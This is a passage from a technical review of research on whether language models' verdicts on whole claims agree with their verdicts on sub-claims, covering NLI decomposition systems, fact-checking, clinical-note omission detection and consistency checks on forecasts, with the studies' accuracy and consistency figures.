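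### What happens when sub-claim labels are wrong?

A system that judges sub-claims first can pass its mistakes on to the final verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Human annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

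The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, whether each full rumour was true or false. They varied the labels and evidence supplied with the sub-claims. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for each label. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The full rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
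| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with the model's predicted labels, each with all the evidence | 0.434 |

Splitting helped most when each sub-claim had the correct label and its own evidence. This setup makes the task easier, because the correct labels reveal much of the answer and the annotators chose the evidence to justify those labels. Without labels, the same evidence gave a slightly lower score than not splitting. When the model relied on its own predicted labels and each sub-claim came with all the evidence, the score fell well below the baseline. The last two rows use a smaller test set, so comparisons with the other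 rows are approximate.

Splitting without labels also failed to help on two other datasets. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on a dataset that covers many topics, and dropped slightly on one about COVID-19, though that drop could have been due to chance.

Akhter and colleagues suggest that a system does less damage if it answers "unverified" when unsure than if it guesses. They compared Qwen3-14B with a smaller specialised network that answered "unverified" more than twice as often. Their evidence is weak. When each sub-claim had its own evidence, F1 was 0.584 with the smaller network's labels and 0.596 with Qwen's, and the smaller network's score varied by about 0.12 between runs. The smaller network also identified only 3.9% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen identified 31.4%.

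These experiments show that wrong judgments of the sub-claims can make the final verdict less accurate. However, the researchers do not report how often Qwen's final verdict agreed with the sub-claim labels it was given.

### Noticing a conflict and ignoring it

Sometimes a model identifies a problem when asked about it directly but does not account for it in its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on fact-checking tasks with four possible verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or conflicts, with some on each side.

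One of the claims is "face masks cause hypoxia," meaning they deprive the body of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The reference label is "conflicting," but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims (18.7%) correctly labeled "conflicting." Four newer models, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The prompt described the label in detail, showed it in three examples and told the models not to reduce a conflict to one side. Models gave one-sided verdicts about as often when the correct answer was "insufficient," so they seem to underuse both labels that take no side.

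Xu then asked the models in a new conversation whether the evidence contained material support for both sides. Two of the four models gave answers that met the study's standards for a valid test. These two recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had given a one-sided verdict. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the cases where a one-sided verdict was correct, so they were not answering "yes" to everything.

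This experiment compares a model's final verdict with its own answer to a narrower question, and the two often disagree. The narrower question is about the evidence, not a sub-claim, so the result is closely related to whole–part inconsistency but not an example of it. The result also depends on the reference labels, which Xu could not confirm independently. A reader could reasonably call "face masks cause hypoxia" false as a general statement even if it is true of some patients, much as people disagree about whether "the patients improved" is true when only some did.

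The models gave fewer one-sided answers when they were made to split up the problem before giving a verdict, but they still gave many. Part of the drop occurred because they began to mislabel one-sided evidence as conflicting.

### Finding what a clinical note leaves out

Some medical practices use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A second model can then check the note against the transcript for errors. To approve the note, this model has to judge a long conjunction of sub-claims, one for each important fact the note should record. Nobody has listed these sub-claims, and if a fact is missing, the note contains no text about it for the model to check.

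Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error. The flawed note omits a statement of fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered one in the rest. The researchers tested eight methods of asking a model to judge a whole note and measured how often it scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When the judges were given one note at a time, as they would be in practice, none of the eight methods flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than correct ones.

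Changing the wording, taking a vote and optimising the prompt automatically did not make these overall judgments usable. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. The researchers did this in two ways:

- A pipeline with a separate check for each fact flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of correct notes.
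- A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of correct ones.

Both methods still miss most omissions, but the pipeline is about nine times as likely to flag a note with an omission as a correct one, and the single prompt is about six times as likely. Roughly a third of the improvement comes from having a list, and the rest from giving a separate verdict on each fact.

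These figures measure accuracy. The study directly compares whole and part judgments only for ten notes on which the pipeline and the best overall judge reached opposite conclusions. A physician on the research team agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from one part of the note but repeated in another. For instance, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's summary, so "yes" is the right answer to whether the note contains it. The correct notes stated 32% of their facts in more than one place. To catch this kind of error, the atom would have to specify where in the note the fact belongs.

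## Can models be made to agree with themselves, and does it make them more accurate?

A program can always make a model's verdicts agree by overwriting some of them, but this need not make them more accurate. In Srikanth and Rudinger's test, replacing GPT-4o's verdicts on whole hypotheses with the labels implied by its verdicts on their sub-claims would lower its accuracy on the hypotheses by 6.6 points. Changing the sub-claim verdicts to fit the whole-hypothesis verdicts would leave that accuracy unchanged.

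Making a model's verdicts agree improves accuracy only if it changes more wrong answers than right ones. Systems that compute the verdict on a hypothesis from the verdicts on its sub-claims have usually lost a little accuracy. Training small models on combined facts raised both accuracy and consistency in most tests. Correcting answers afterwards brought the largest gains, but on questions that the models had answered very badly.

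### Judging spans of the hypothesis

Stacey and colleagues' 2022 system, SLR-NLI, labels spans of the hypothesis and uses fixed rules to combine those labels into one for the whole hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The system cuts the hypothesis at its noun phrases into "a man," "in a wetsuit," "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard." It labels only the surfboard span neutral, so it labels the whole hypothesis neutral, and readers can see which span led to that label.

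SNLI has labels for hypotheses but none for spans, so the system has to learn span labels indirectly. It uses two detectors, one for neutral spans and one for contradictory spans. Each detector gives every span a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a detection. If s₁, …, sₘ are one detector's scores for a hypothesis and y is its target, the training penalty is:

(max(s₁, …, sₘ) − y)²

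When y is 0, the penalty shrinks only if the highest score falls, so every span has to score low. When y is 1, one high score is enough. The consistency rules supply the targets:

| Label of the hypothesis | Target for the neutral detector | Target for the contradiction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0 |
| Contradiction | No target | 1 |

A contradictory hypothesis may or may not contain a neutral span as well, so the neutral detector learns nothing from it.

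On SNLI, the system scored 90.33%, against 90.77% for an ordinary BERT model. Earlier systems that applied logical rules to SNLI had lost 3 to 10 points. Stacey and colleagues also compared the span labels with words that people highlighted as the reason for each label, and 84.75% of the span labels were consistent with the highlighting.

The system tended to rely on long spans made by joining neighbouring ones. Hiding the long spans in a tenth of the training examples raised span accuracy to 87.91% but did not improve accuracy on whole hypotheses.

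As with induced labels, one mislabeled span can determine the output. When a premise mentions a girl and "another person," the system sometimes labels the span "a man" as a contradiction, although the other person may be a man.

Working with spans helped most when training data was scarce. Stacey and colleagues trained a version on only 1,000 SNLI examples, together with the highlighted words, and tested it on MultiNLI, which has more varied texts. It scored 57.1% and 54.8% on the two halves of the test, compared with 49.2% and 48.5% for BERT, and did no worse than BERT on SNLI.

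It did not help on HANS, a test whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words. Both systems scored about 50%, which is chance. In one example, the premise is "the doctor was paid by the actor," and the hypothesis is "the doctor paid the actor." The doctor, the actor and the payment all appear in the premise, but the hypothesis reverses who paid whom, which short spans do not capture.

### Splitting the premise instead

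Stacey and colleagues' 2024 system, FGLR, keeps the hypothesis whole and splits the premise into facts. Its default answer is therefore "neutral," whereas SLR-NLI's is "entailment." FGLR guarantees that its verdict is consistent with its judgments of the premise's facts, but it does not judge the hypothesis's atoms.

On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), judging the premise one fact at a time improved accuracy only when the model was also trained on facts. An ordinary model scored 58.5% when it read the whole premise and 54.9% when it judged one fact at a time. Adding a fact written with the hypothesis in view raised the second score to 57.4%, and training on facts as well raised it to 60.7%. The gain disappeared with a larger base model. It also did not carry over reliably to other datasets, where the smaller version lost more than four points on two and gained eleven on a third.

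*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) presents JEDI, a system that marks spans of the premise, so it needs no language model to write facts. JEDI first labels the premise and hypothesis as a whole. If that label is neutral, it stops. Otherwise it looks for a span with the same label, and outputs "neutral" if it finds none.

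JEDI makes its verdicts agree by answering "neutral" whenever the whole and the parts disagree, which made it less accurate on ANLI. Using only its verdict on the whole hypothesis, it was right 68.2% of the time. Requiring a matching span lowered this to 65.6%, and using only the spans lowered it to 59.7%.

JEDI scored 76.9% on HANS, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary model and 33.0% for a version that splits more crudely, by labelling single words. Popovič and Färber emphasise JEDI's robustness because it beat the single-word version, but it was no more robust than the ordinary model.

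The table compares each system with an ordinary model of the same type, in percent.

| System | What it splits | Test set and base model | Ordinary model | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLR-NLI | Hypothesis | SNLI, BERT | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| SLR-NLI | Hypothesis | ANLI, DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| SLR-NLI | Hypothesis | ANLI, DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 64.1 |
| FGLR | Premise | ANLI, DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 60.7 |
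| FGLR | Premise | ANLI, DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| JEDI | Premise | ANLI, DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| JEDI | Premise | ANLI, DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 65.6 |

Accuracy rose in only one of the seven comparisons. But users of these systems can see which part produced the label, which gives them an explanation for it.

### Training models on atoms

As described earlier, accuracy falls slightly when labels are computed from atoms. If wrong atom verdicts cause such losses, training on atoms should reduce them. Huang tested this with Atomic-SNLI, a training set of 625,281 premise-atom pairs.

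Huang labelled every atom of an entailed hypothesis "entailment," following the entailment rule. The label of a neutral or contradictory hypothesis does not reveal which atom is responsible, so Huang used existing NLI models to identify it. Huang then added neutral atoms taken from other examples and contradictory atoms that a language model wrote by altering entailed ones. NLI models were also used to filter these additions, so a model trained on the data may learn the NLI models' mistakes.

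The table shows accuracy for DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, a small model, after training on ordinary SNLI and after training on atoms. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of hypotheses.

| Atoms in the hypothesis | Hypotheses | Trained on SNLI (%) | Trained on atoms (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 881 | 84.22 | 85.93 | +15 |
| 3 | 149 | 76.51 | 86.58 | +15 |
| 4 | 25 | 88.00 | 72.00 | −4 |

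The ten-point gain on three-atom hypotheses amounts to 15 more correct answers, and the sixteen-point loss on four-atom hypotheses to four fewer. Across all 1,057 hypotheses with two or more atoms, the net gain is 26 correct answers, or about 2.5 points. Two other small models, BERT and ELECTRA, also gained on two and three atoms and lost on four. Huang attributes the losses to a shortage of long examples, but the 25 four-atom test cases are too few to show how serious the losses are.

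### Adding probabilities instead of applying rules

To get these scores, Huang did not use the strict rules for induced labels. The model gives each atom a probability for each of the three labels. Huang added up the probabilities for each label across the atoms and chose the label with the largest total. In the following invented case, the premise entails the hypothesis:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
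|---|---|---|---|
| First atom | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Second atom | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Third atom | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The model wrongly labels the third atom "neutral" by a small margin, so the strict rules wrongly label the whole hypothesis "neutral". Adding the probabilities gives the right answer because the two confident verdicts outweigh the narrow error.

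The same tolerance causes errors when the exceptional atom is judged correctly. In the lawn mower example, the premise entails four atoms and contradicts two. If a model is certain and correct about all six, its probabilities add up to 4 for entailment and 2 for contradiction, so the method labels a false hypothesis "entailment". The method therefore no longer guarantees that the verdict on the hypothesis agrees with the verdicts on its atoms. It is more accurate than the strict rules only where it prevents more errors from mistaken atom verdicts than it causes by outvoting correct ones.

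That was the case in Huang's data, as a second comparison shows. The figures are percentages for DeBERTa-v3-xsmall.

| How the label is reached | 2 atoms | 3 atoms | 4 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 77.07 | 77.85 | 36.00 |
| Added probabilities | 80.59 | 82.55 | 52.00 |
| Judging the whole sentence | 88.42 | 89.26 | 72.00 |

The scores in the middle row are lower than those in the previous table, although both seem to describe the same model and method. Huang does not explain the difference. By either set of scores, judging the whole sentence was more accurate for sentences with two or three atoms. The gap in this table is about seven or eight points, though Huang calls the two approaches comparable for these sentences.

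The strict rules did worst on entailment, recovering 6 of the 29 three-atom hypotheses with that reference label (the 29 is inferred from the percentages). Adding probabilities recovered 13, and judging the whole sentence recovered 20. If the model's errors were independent, recovering 6 of 29 would mean it accepted each atom only about 59% of the time, since 0.59³ is about 0.21. Yet it accepted 91% of entailed single-atom hypotheses.

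Ordinary slips therefore probably don't explain everything, and some of the atoms may be faulty. For instance, when Huang's program split "A girl is swinging rather high," it produced "The girl is rather high," which no longer describes the swinging.

### Does the entailment rule itself fail?

Huang concludes that the rule "fails in practice" because models judge atoms poorly, and adds that even perfect atom judgments would often lead to the wrong label for the sentence. The experiments support the first claim, since unreliable atom verdicts do produce unreliable labels, but none tested the second by applying the rule to correct atom verdicts.

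The entailment rule is logically guaranteed to hold when the atoms are valid and complete. If the atom verdicts are correct but the rule's label differs from the reference label, either the reference label is mistaken or the atoms are flawed. If the reference label is correct, the list of atoms must be incomplete when the rule wrongly predicts entailment, and an atom must be invalid when the rule wrongly excludes it. Huang also uses the rule to build the training set.

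Huang also lists the independence of atoms as an assumption. The entailment rule holds without it, but dependence between atoms matters for contradictions, as in the example of the two women and one umbrella.

A direct test would require people to label only about 2,300 atoms, which make up the 1,057 hypotheses with several atoms. A program could then apply the rules to those labels. Any remaining errors would come from the splitting, the reference labels or conflicts spread over several atoms.

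### Training on combined facts

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, trained general language models on statements joined by "and" and "or." They write LLM(p) = 1 if the model accepts a statement p and 0 if it rejects it. A consistent model must satisfy:

LLM(p ∧ q) = LLM(p) ∧ LLM(q)

Similar rules cover "or" and "not." The rule for "or" holds here because the model has to treat every fact in the supplied context as true and every other fact as false, so no claim is left undecided. The rule would fail in ordinary NLI, as in the earlier example of the train that arrives at 8 or at 9.

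The facts come from three knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as two things and a relation, such as Thomas Mann, "award winner" and the Nobel Prize in Literature. The prompt lists related facts from the graph and asks whether one fact, or a combination, is correct. The researchers negate a fact by replacing one of the things in it, for example by naming somewhere other than Hanoi as the capital of Vietnam, so a model can pass the negation test without reading the word "not."

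In one violation, Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, accepted the statement that Brazil competes in artistic gymnastics and that the 2012 Summer Olympics included the sport. Both parts are true, but when asked about each separately, the model accepted the one about the Olympics and rejected the one about Brazil. Under the rule, it should then have rejected the combined statement too. Since the combined statement is true, the model's mistake was its answer about Brazil. Most of GPT-4o's failures on SNLI also came from a wrong answer about a part.

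Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) three small models on 4,000 questions with correct answers, without rewarding agreement itself. They prove that a model is consistent on a combination if it judges the combination and all its parts correctly, and they expected greater accuracy to make the models more consistent.

Averaged over 21 combinations of model, dataset and question type, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. Consistency rose in 17 of the 21 combinations, and accuracy rose or stayed the same in all 17. For Llama2-7B on "and" questions from the training graph, accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.87 and consistency from 0.47 to 0.86.

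The four cases where consistency fell all involved "or." On one graph, Gemma-2B's accuracy on these questions rose from 0.75 to 0.88, while its consistency fell from 0.98 to 0.87. A model that accepts nearly every statement would have similar starting scores. Its accuracy would be about 0.75, because a statement with "or" is true 75% of the time if each half is independently true half the time. Its consistency would be high because it would usually accept both the statement and its halves. Training such a model to reject false statements could therefore make it less consistent.

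A related test used the logical equivalence of "not (p or q)" and "not p and not q." Before training, Llama2-13B accepted both forms every time, so its consistency was 1.00, but its accuracy was 0.25. After training that included a few examples of such rules, its accuracy rose to 0.99 while its consistency fell slightly, to 0.98.

Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B also did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a text) as fine-tuning continued. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early.

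### GPT-4o and the effect of instructions

Ghosh and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o, but they measured it on about 1,000 questions for most types of statement:

| Type of statement | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts and their negations | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| p and q | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| p or q | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| p and (q or r) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| p or (q and r) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| "There exists …" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
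| Chains of two facts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o did well on a single "and" or "or" and worse on mixtures. The low consistency on chains is weaker evidence, because the test treats "Oceania contains New Zealand, and New Zealand contains Auckland" as equivalent to "Oceania contains Auckland." The chain implies the conclusion, but not the reverse. The conclusion may also be missing from the listed facts, so a model could reasonably accept one statement and reject the other.

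A short instruction to answer "yes" when the fact is in the context and "no" otherwise raised GPT-4o's accuracy and consistency on single facts from 0.91 to 0.98. The same instruction raised Llama2-70B's consistency from 0.53 to 0.99 but lowered Llama2-7B's from 0.76 to 0.64. Since the instruction states what counts as a correct fact, some of the larger models' earlier inconsistency may have come from an unclear question.

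Better prompts do not always help. When Gu and Chen changed the prompt for their reworded logic questions, the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all five versions stayed at 86.6%. For GPT-5.4-mini it rose by 1.4 points, which could be chance. They conclude that the gap reflects what the models can do. The new prompt may have made little difference because the questions were already precise.

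### Penalising disagreement during training

Training can also target agreement directly. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) uses a "semantic loss," a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities make a broken rule more likely. Take the rule that if the hypothesis is true, its atom is true. If the model gives the hypothesis probability h and the atom probability a, and the loss treats the two as independent, the penalty is:

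−log(1 − h(1 − a))

With h = 0.9 and a = 0.4, the chance of a broken rule is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Raising a to 0.9 cuts this to 0.09, and so does lowering h to 0.15. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which belief was wrong. That information has to come from known facts. Given some known facts, the trained model could form beliefs about new ones that were consistent with them.

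*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) trains a checker that reads a model's internal activity. One constraint requires the probabilities of an assertion and its opposite to add up to one. A checker could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the method adds other constraints. The checker must treat lines of reasoning that reach the same answer alike, and at least one of the proposed answers is assumed to be correct. Logic does not guarantee that last assumption, which depends on the model's ability.

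Models still often contradict themselves when a question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models give the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, so one of the two answers must be wrong. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

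Researchers trained models to shift their preferences when a question is negated, requiring a larger shift when the original answer was more confident. This reduced the failures and damaged general abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

### Correcting answers with logical constraints

A program can also leave the model unchanged and look for the set of answers that best fits both the model's scores and the rules. Junias and Pacheco (2026) do this in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* for multiple-choice questions whose options combine two answers with "and," "or" or "neither … nor." Each question has four options, exactly one of which is correct. One question is what you would use to write on a whiteboard, and an option might be "a marker and chalk."

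The method has four steps:

1. A program splits each option into its two atoms and lists every distinct atom once.
2. For each atom, the model chooses between two opposite statements, for example that chalk is or is not something you would use on a whiteboard. The probabilities of the two choices become scores that add up to one.
3. A formula fitted to training examples adjusts the scores, because the model tends to be overconfident.
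4. An optimiser marks each atom true or false so that the total score is as high as possible and exactly one option comes out correct.

Suppose that the scores for "true" are 0.90 for a marker, 0.45 for a dry-erase pen, 0.30 for chalk and 0.10 for a crayon. If each is judged separately, only the marker passes 0.5, so no option with "and" is correct. If the options include "a marker and a dry-erase pen" and "a marker and chalk," the optimiser has to change the verdict on an atom. Marking the pen true lowers the total by 0.10, compared with 0.40 for chalk, so the optimiser marks the pen true and chooses the right option, "a marker and a dry-erase pen."

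Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score (out of 100) rose from 48.3 to 77.0 on commonsense questions and from 47.6 to 75.6 on reading comprehension. Four other models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, also improved by at least 17 points on both.

Almost all of the gain came from "or," "neither … nor" and questions that mix the operators. The score on "neither … nor" commonsense questions rose from 13.9 to 76.8. Scores on "and" questions, which correspond to an ordinary hypothesis and its sub-claims, fell slightly for commonsense and rose about four points for reading comprehension.

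Simpler methods achieved most of the optimiser's improvement. Applying each operator's meaning to the separate atom judgments, or multiplying their probabilities, came within 3.6 points of the optimiser on commonsense questions and 2.5 on reading comprehension. These models could judge single answers fairly well but were very bad at combining them, so almost any sound way of combining them helped. On SNLI, models already judge whole hypotheses well, so there is much less to gain.

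The remaining errors come from misjudged atoms. If every atom were labeled correctly, the method would always choose the right option, because each question has exactly one. On commonsense questions, the model judged 83.0% of atoms correctly, and the method chose the right option 75.8% of the time.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's answers with a rule about negation. (This is not the Huang who built Atomic-SNLI.) The model labels a hypothesis true, false or unknown given some premises. If the premises are consistent, negating the hypothesis must swap "true" and "false" and leave "unknown" unchanged.

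Their program asks about the hypothesis and about its negation, then compares the answers:

- If one answer is "true" and the other "false," the program keeps them.
- If either answer is "unknown," it asks that question again and tells the model to keep "unknown" only if it can name the missing fact.
- If one side now has a definite answer and the other does not, the definite answer settles both.
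- If both sides are still unknown, it asks whether the premises entail each one, yes or no. It commits only if exactly one answer is "yes."
- If the two definite answers conflict, another prompt makes the model choose between them.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 204 logic problems from the FOLIO dataset, written in formal notation where negation is unambiguous. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered without written reasoning, so these scores understate what they can do.

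Claude improved on problems that the premises settle, giving about 22 more correct answers, but on the 69 problems where "unknown" was correct, its wrong definite answers rose from 13 to 21. GPT-5.2 made eight such errors both before and after.

The source of the gain is uncertain. Claude had answered "unknown" to 75.5% of the problems, although that was the right answer for only about a third of them. Any method that made it commit to an answer more often might have raised its score, even without a comparison to the negation.

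The program also needed between four and five model calls per problem on average. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question that many times and taking the most common answer. They list that comparison and a test on problems in ordinary language as next steps.

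## Can disagreement reveal errors when the right answer is unknown?

If a model's answers cannot all be true, at least one is wrong, and an overseer can see this without knowing the right answer. In tests on captions, finance questions and probability problems, inconsistent answers were wrong more often than consistent ones. But many errors cause no inconsistency, and when there is one, it does not show which answer is wrong.

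### Checks without a reference answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes consistency checks for models that outperform the people who oversee them. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to survive the group stage to win. Surviving the group stage is a valid atom of winning the tournament, and a hypothesis can't be more probable than any of its valid atoms. An overseer could have applied this rule in 2023, three years before the tournament.

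Their clearest case of a model better than its overseers is the chess program Leela Chess Zero. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its score by more than 0.25. At least one of the two scores must then be badly wrong, and a beginner can see that without knowing which.

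Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts. They had no test of "A and B" as such, but their test of Bayes' rule comes close:

Pr(A | B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A)

Bayes' rule can be written as P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A), where both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 broke this rule strongly in 58.8% of 51 sets of questions, compared with 10.9% for the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. But a discrepancy counted as strong above 0.04 for Bayes' rule and above 0.2 for opposites, because the researchers took the square root of the Bayes' rule discrepancy before applying the cutoff.

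### A conjunction test for forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) added a direct test of claims joined by "and." One set of questions asks whether the United States will pass a certain law on AI by 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. The model answers each question separately. To be consistent, its probability for "both" must fall between the lower and upper limits set by the other two probabilities.

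The table shows four of their ten checks. The violation rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and count only violations at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The correlations are between inconsistency and Brier score across several forecasters. The Brier score measures how far forecasts fall from what happened. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from prediction markets and the second is for questions written from news articles.

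| Check | Rule | o1-mini's violations (%) | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | If A implies B, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) | 27 / 18 | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And | Pr(A and B) lies within its limits | 24 / 23 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 58 / 52 | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 41 / 66 | 0.92 / 0.71 |

The "and" check allows a range of answers, while the negation check allows only one, which helps explain why o1-mini failed the "and" check less often. The conditional check has the strongest link with accuracy, perhaps because it is hard to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the other three checks but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

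More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, partly because stronger models are better at both. Because these correlations compare whole forecasters, they can't tell us how likely any single inconsistent answer is to be wrong. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts to satisfy a chosen consistency check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

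### How informative is a violation on SNLI?

The SNLI scores allow an estimate for single answers. Srikanth and Rudinger do not make the calculation below, but it needs only their published percentages and Bayes' rule. Let R mean that the whole verdict is right and C that it is consistent with the atom verdicts:

Pr(R | C) = Pr(R) × Pr(C | R) ÷ Pr(C)

Llama-3-70B was right on 87.7% of whole hypotheses, consistent on 89.5% of those, and consistent on 84.2% of all examples. When its verdicts agree, the chance that the whole verdict is right is:

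0.877 × 0.895 ÷ 0.842 ≈ 0.93

When they disagree, it is:

0.877 × (1 − 0.895) ÷ (1 − 0.842) ≈ 0.58

The table gives the results for all six models, in percent. The last column shows the share of wrong whole verdicts that come with a disagreement.

| Model | Right when verdicts agree | Right when verdicts disagree | Wrong verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 74 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 76 | 25 |
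| Llama-3-70B | 93 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93 | 53 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89 | 63 | 53 |

Disagreement is a useful warning of errors for Llama-3-70B but a weak one for GPT-4o. A person who rechecked every example where Llama-3-70B's verdicts disagree would recheck 158 of the 1,000 examples and find about 66 of its 123 wrong verdicts, compared with about 19 in a random sample of 158. For GPT-4o, the person would recheck 121 examples and find about 29 of 115 wrong verdicts, compared with 14 in a random sample of the same size. Agreement is even less informative for GPT-4o, raising the chance of a right verdict only from 88.5% to 90%.

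For all six models, the verdict on the whole hypothesis is more likely to be right than wrong even when it disagrees with the verdicts on the sub-claims, so a program that overturned every such verdict would introduce more errors than it corrected.

### Seven frontier models and the law of total probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tests whether a model gives a claim the same probability when it judges the claim directly as when it goes through an intermediate question.

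In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the paper's record. By the law of total probability, the chance of closure is an average over the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. With the correct values:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Here 0.258 is the chance that the Gazette is careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The model gives each of these three probabilities, and the overall chance of closure, in a separate conversation. Potash then compares the overall chance the model gave with the one computed from the other three probabilities.

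Some of the problems are whole–part checks. They concern a claim made of several sub-claims, such as that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author. If a sub-claim a is false, the whole claim H is false too, so that half of the average vanishes and the law becomes:

Pr(H) = Pr(a) × Pr(H | a)

This is the conditional check from the forecasting study. Every problem also has a computed correct answer, so consistency can be compared with accuracy for each problem.

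Potash measures the gap between the two answers in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap in the table estimates what remains after removing the variation between three wordings of a question. The last two columns give the direct answer's average error when the gap is small (0.1 or less) and when it is large (above 0.5), with the number of large gaps among 130 checks in brackets.

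| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error, small gap | Error, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

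The average gap varies about 4.5-fold between models and is less than two percentage points for the two best. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, so rephrasing the questions would not remove their inconsistency. GLM has the same average gap as Gemini, but most of GLM's gap seems to be noise. These estimates come from only 57 problems and have wide margins of error. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

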